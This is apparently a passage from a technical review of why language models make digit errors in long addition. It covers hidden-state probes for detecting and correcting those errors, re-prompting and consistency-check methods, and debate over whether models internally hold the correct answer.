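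Nine of the 13 errors by Gemini 4 Argon also came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished all their answers, and their seven wrong sums had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single wrong digit could be a copying error, a misread digit or a carry slip. Hundreds of wrong digits suggest the model dropped or repeated a digit, which shifted the rest. Mohsenvand did not sort the errors by cause, so we don't know whether borderline carries are still a weak point.

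The internal digit structure matters less when a model writes out its working. The model can copy each column into its reasoning, add it and write down the carry, so it doesn't have to estimate a carry from many columns at once or hold all the digits of a long answer in one hidden state. But it must copy accurately and keep its place, which is harder when the numbers are a thousand digits long.

Mohsenvand's own system, also called Sketchpad, uses an ordinary program to keep track of place. The program shows Qwen3.5-0.8B one column at a time as a small image, and the model returns the digit and the carry. Addition requires only 242 possible images, and all the operations together require 2,446. The original model passed only 12 of the 2,446, so it had to learn the steps. After training, it handled every image correctly, and the system solved all 220 problems in the comparison. Mohsenvand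 also proved that a model that is right on every image will be right on numbers of any length, provided that the program follows a correct procedure and shows no other images. Once the model had learned the steps, length no longer caused errors, because the program kept the columns aligned and stored each carry exactly.

A model that can run code doesn't need to add the numbers itself. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could write short Python programs. The remaining errors occurred when it ran no code or copied the result incorrectly.

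## Detecting and correcting digit errors from hidden states

A model's hidden state might reveal an error that can't be seen in a bare answer such as 391. Yucheng Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and Mrinmaya Sachan tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (posted July 2025). They had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000.

Gemma got 3,329 of 319,972 such sums wrong (1.04%). The hundreds digit, which Gemma writes first, was wrong in all but one of these answers. Sun and colleagues therefore probed the hidden state at the equals sign for the hundreds digit alone. They chose 800 sums, half of which Gemma had got wrong, and used 70% to train the probes and 30% to test them.

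### Four probes for one digit

They compared four kinds of probe at every layer:

| Probe | How it predicts the digit | Weights per entry of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One output, rounded to a whole number | 1 |
| Circular | The angle of a point in a plane | 2 |
| Logistic | Ten scores, of which the highest wins | 10 |
| MLP | Ten scores, computed through a hidden layer | 512, plus a second layer |

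The circular, logistic and MLP probes could all read the digit that Gemma was about to write. Their accuracy rose with depth and leveled off at about 92% in the last four or five of the 26 layers. The linear probe did poorly throughout.

A linear probe with one output needs a direction along which the digits lie in order. The hundreds digit in these sums is always between 2 and 9, and these eight digits cover 252° of a digit circle. No projection onto a line keeps them in order, because an arc longer than 180° doubles back when projected.

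Sun and colleagues take the success of such a small circular probe as support for a circular code. The logistic probe did equally well without assuming any particular arrangement, so the scores alone don't show that the code is circular. The experiment also can't show whether 9 and 0 are neighbors, because no hundreds digit was 0.

### Reading the correct digit in a wrong answer

The researchers then trained the same probes to predict the correct digit instead of the one Gemma wrote. Accuracy again exceeded 90% in the deeper layers. A probe that copied Gemma's output would have scored 50%, because half the outputs were wrong. To reach 90% overall, a probe must be right on at least 80% of the sums that Gemma got wrong.

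Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes found the correct digit by doing the addition themselves. They trained MLP probes to read the digits of the two operands at layer 5, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. Probes for the correct answer succeeded only at much deeper layers. The researchers reason that probes doing the addition themselves should have succeeded as soon as the operands were readable.

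This check has limits. Training six probes to read one digit each is easier than training one probe to find all six digits and add them, especially from 560 examples. Even so, the six probes would read all the digits correctly in only 78% of sums if their errors were independent. Deeper layers may also hold partial results, such as the column sum and the carry, leaving the probe only a simple last step. Sun and colleagues similarly think that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and that the evidence does not justify claiming a clean representation of the correct answer.

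### Error detectors

Sun and colleagues tested five error detectors. The first uses one circular probe to predict the digit Gemma will write and another to predict the correct digit, and reports an error if the two predictions differ. The second and third do the same with logistic and MLP probes. The fourth uses the difference between the angles of two circular probes trained together. The fifth is a single MLP trained directly to predict whether the answer is right. Most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy in the later layers, and the best came close to 95%.

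These figures depend on the balanced data. In ordinary use, about 1% of Gemma's answers would be wrong, and a detector that was right 95% of the time would raise about five false alarms for every error it caught.

The balanced data may also have made the task easier. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Gemma 2 2B made most of its errors on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, which are about 10% of random sums. If nearly all of the errors in the balanced data came from such sums, they would make up nearly all of the incorrect answers but only about 9% of the correct ones, so a detector could reach 95% accuracy just by recognizing them. A probe could find the correct digit in a similar way. Only two digits are possible in such a sum, so if Gemma has probably chosen the wrong one, the other is probably right. Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were in these sums. Repeating the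 experiment only on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, half of them answered correctly, would remove the shortcut.

The detectors also worked on written reasoning. Sun and colleagues took word problems from GSM8K that need only addition, replaced their numbers with ones from 100 to 999, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. In one problem, Gemma gave 2745 pounds of flour instead of 2645. Detectors trained only on plain sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves. When Gemma could phrase its reasoning freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

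Output probabilities might detect many of the same errors. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested error detectors on ten datasets and found that probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than a method that uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Probes did better when they were trained and tested on the same dataset. On math questions, the probe for Llama 3 8B scored 0.95 and the best method based on probabilities scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.92 and 0.71. Sun and colleagues do not compare their detectors with output probabilities.

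### Asking the model to try again

Sun and colleagues used the single MLP detector to decide when Gemma should repeat a step. When the detector flagged a step, they re-prompted Gemma by adding a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:", followed by the equation up to the equals sign.

Among 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. The two mildest messages corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 right answers unchanged. Stronger wording didn't help. Telling Gemma that the step was "definitely wrong" corrected 16 errors and made one right answer wrong. About half the steps in the dataset were wrong, so the detector missed nearly half of the errors, and re-prompting fixed only about 6% of all errors.

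The success rate is low partly because Gemma repeats the sum with the same parameters, so a carry that was hard to decide the first time is still hard. Small models are also poor at checking sums. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters as they judged solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The models relied on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the two written results. They computed the real sum only in higher layers, too late for the comparison.

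When both written results were wrong in the same way, Qwen2.5 1.5B judged only 12% of the test pairs correctly. Copying information from layer 22 back to layer 1 raised its accuracy by about 81 percentage points. In this experiment the model judged a finished solution, whereas re-prompting asks for a new calculation, so the result explains at most part of Gemma's difficulty.

### Checking the column sum against the carry

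Wen and colleagues correct digits without asking the model anything. Their method uses two MLP probes on the final layer. One reads the last digit of the column sum, *r*, and the other reads the carry potential, Φ, which gives the carry when rounded down. The method then compares these readings with the digit the model has chosen:

1. Take every value within a tolerance δ of the reading of Φ and round it down. The results are the plausible carries.
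2. Add each plausible carry to *r* and keep the last digit. If the model's digit is among the results, leave it alone.
3. Otherwise, replace it with (*r* + Φ rounded down) mod 10.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-4B had to add 651507672825, 369229089834 and 294552136401. The correct answer is 1315288899060. The model wrote 131528 correctly and then a 9 instead of an 8. The digits in this column are 7, 9 and 2, which add up to 18, so *r* is 8. The lower columns add up to 899,060, so the potential is 0.899 and the correct carry is 0. The model apparently added a carry of 1.

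The next step depends on the probe's reading of the potential. The table shows three possible readings, assuming the other probe reads *r* correctly. It also shows what the method would do if the model had correctly written 8.

| Reading of Φ | Wrong 9, δ = 0 | Wrong 9, δ = 0.1 | Correct 8, δ = 0 | Correct 8, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | Changed to 8 | Changed to 8 | Kept | Kept |
| 0.93 | Changed to 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
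| 1.02 | Kept | Kept | Changed to 9 | Kept |

With no tolerance, the method corrects more errors but also makes a right answer wrong when the probe's reading falls on the wrong side of 1. A tolerance of 0.1 keeps the right answer, but the method then also accepts a wrong digit when the reading is close to 1.

The results for Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers show the same trade-off. Wen and colleagues compared their method with replacement, steering and re-prompting. Replacement trains a probe to predict the correct digit and writes whatever the probe predicts. Steering pushes the hidden state toward the digit that a probe predicts.

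| Method | Digits correct | Whole answers correct | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26% | 28.1% | | |
| Consistency check, δ = 0 | 87.27% | 23.2% | 44.39% | 94.07% |
| Consistency check, δ = 0.05 | 88.87% | 29.0% | 35.51% | 96.75% |
| **Consistency check, δ = 0.1** | **89.56%** | **32.4%** | 30.46% | 98.13% |
| Replacement | 89.13% | 30.0% | 31.73% | 97.65% |
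| Steering | 88.27% | 28.2% | 30.58% | 96.97% |
| Re-prompting | 79.90% | 26.1% | 0.08% | 99.98% |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the check removed about a quarter of the wrong digits. With no tolerance, it still improved digit accuracy but lowered the share of completely correct answers, since one new mistake makes an answer wrong. Both measures peaked at a tolerance of 0.12, with 89.73% of digits and 33.0% of whole answers correct.

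The best method varied by model. At a tolerance of 0.05, the check raised digit accuracy in Gemma 3 4B from 72.86% to 85.98%, slightly more than replacement did. In Qwen3-8B, which added twelve-digit numbers, replacement raised accuracy from 93.29% to 95.47%, while the check raised it to at most 94.62%.

Wen and colleagues trained both of their probes on the true column sums and carry potentials, so their check depends partly on outside supervision, as replacement does. The two methods therefore differ less than they suggest when they argue that the check relies on the model's own internal consistency. At the fifth digit, the check fixed a smaller share of off-by-one errors (15%) than of other errors (25%). This makes sense, because a tolerance lets through the errors closest to a carry boundary. Wen and colleagues say the check mainly targets off-by-one errors because these made up 89% of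 the errors it fixed at that digit, but most errors there were off by one to begin with.

### Why re-prompting gave such different results

In Sun and colleagues' study, re-prompting corrected 11.8% of the errors that the detector had flagged. Wen and colleagues report a correction rate of 0.08%, but they count all wrong digits, including those that their detector missed. This difference in counting can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold unless Wen and colleagues' detector missed nearly all the errors.

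The tasks also differed in that Gemma could redo a whole sum of two short numbers, while Qwen3-4B had to redo a single digit of a much longer sum, with the digits it had already written still in the prompt. This matters after a first mistake. In the example above, the model wrote 9 instead of 8 and then continued with 000 instead of 899, which kept the total close to the right one. Asking it to redo one of those zeros would leave the wrong 9 in place.

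Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's stored activations for the earlier text lead it to repeat the same error, and that a mild message can't correct a mistake made with high confidence. They did not test either explanation, and neither accounts for the fact that the same procedure corrected 17.57% of wrong digits in Gemma 3 4B and 8.43% in Qwen3-8B. The very low correction rate therefore seems specific to Qwen3-4B.

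That figure also needs some caution. If re-prompting preserved 99.98% of the right digits and corrected almost none of the wrong ones, accuracy should have stayed near 86%, but it fell to 79.90%. The added text may have caused errors in later digits that the two rates do not measure.

In the other two models, re-prompting changed 6% to 9% of the correct digits, and accuracy also fell. A similar failure occurs with longer reasoning. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes that could often detect whether a model's solution to a math problem was wrong. Making two Qwen2.5 models revise every solution lowered their accuracy by 3 percentage points. Even requesting revisions only for solutions known to be wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point.

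### Whether the model knows the correct digit

Both arithmetic studies conclude that a model often holds the correct answer internally when it writes a wrong one. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-4B than for Gemma, since the replacement probe that Wen and colleagues trained to find the correct digit recovered it in only about a third of errors. Their sums were harder, but their data also contained right and wrong digits in natural proportions.

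The model might not represent the correct digit even when a probe can read it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria for representation that the philosopher Harding proposed. The activations must carry information about the thing represented, and the system must use that information for its task. The correct digit meets the first criterion whenever a probe can read it, but it probably doesn't meet the second, because the model wrote a different digit. The column sum and the carry potential are better candidates. A model that used both but rounded a noisy potential to the wrong carry would make the kind of error that Wen and colleagues observed.

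*Inside-Out* (2025) sets a different standard for factual questions, under which a model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal activations identifies correct answers clearly better than any method that uses only its output probabilities. By this standard, the off-by-one errors may not involve hidden knowledge. When a model writes 9 in a close call between 8 and 9, its output probabilities probably show 8 as the second most likely digit. Neither arithmetic study reports how often the correct digit ranked second.

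Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, ask separately whether a particular probe can find the right answer and whether the model selects it, without using the word "know". In most of the models they tested on factual questions, raising the support for the correct first token to its usual level in successful answers was enough to make the model select it in most failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong. A sum written one digit at a time would have the same problem, because correcting the first digit doesn't guarantee that the rest will be right.

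Counting provides stronger evidence that hidden states can encode the right number even when the model's answer is wrong. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models how many words were in a list of 3 to 15. When a model was wrong, a linear probe found the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Always guessing the most common true count among the errors would have been right only 11% to 26% of the time. A probe for the number the model wrote did worse on the same hidden states, at 40% to 76%, so the probes for the true count were not simply adjusting the model's answer. However, the probes did not work on lists longer than those they were trained on.

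In other cases, the model never seems to compute the right answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examines problems that require a model to recall two numbers and add them without writing anything down. When DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 failed, the two numbers were easier to read from their hidden states than when they succeeded, but the sum was almost entirely absent. The sum appeared among the top two number tokens 10 to 16 times more often when the models succeeded. The method looks for tokens directly, so a trained probe might have found a weaker trace of the sum. But if the model never added the numbers, a probe could only recover the sum from the hidden state by doing the addition itself.
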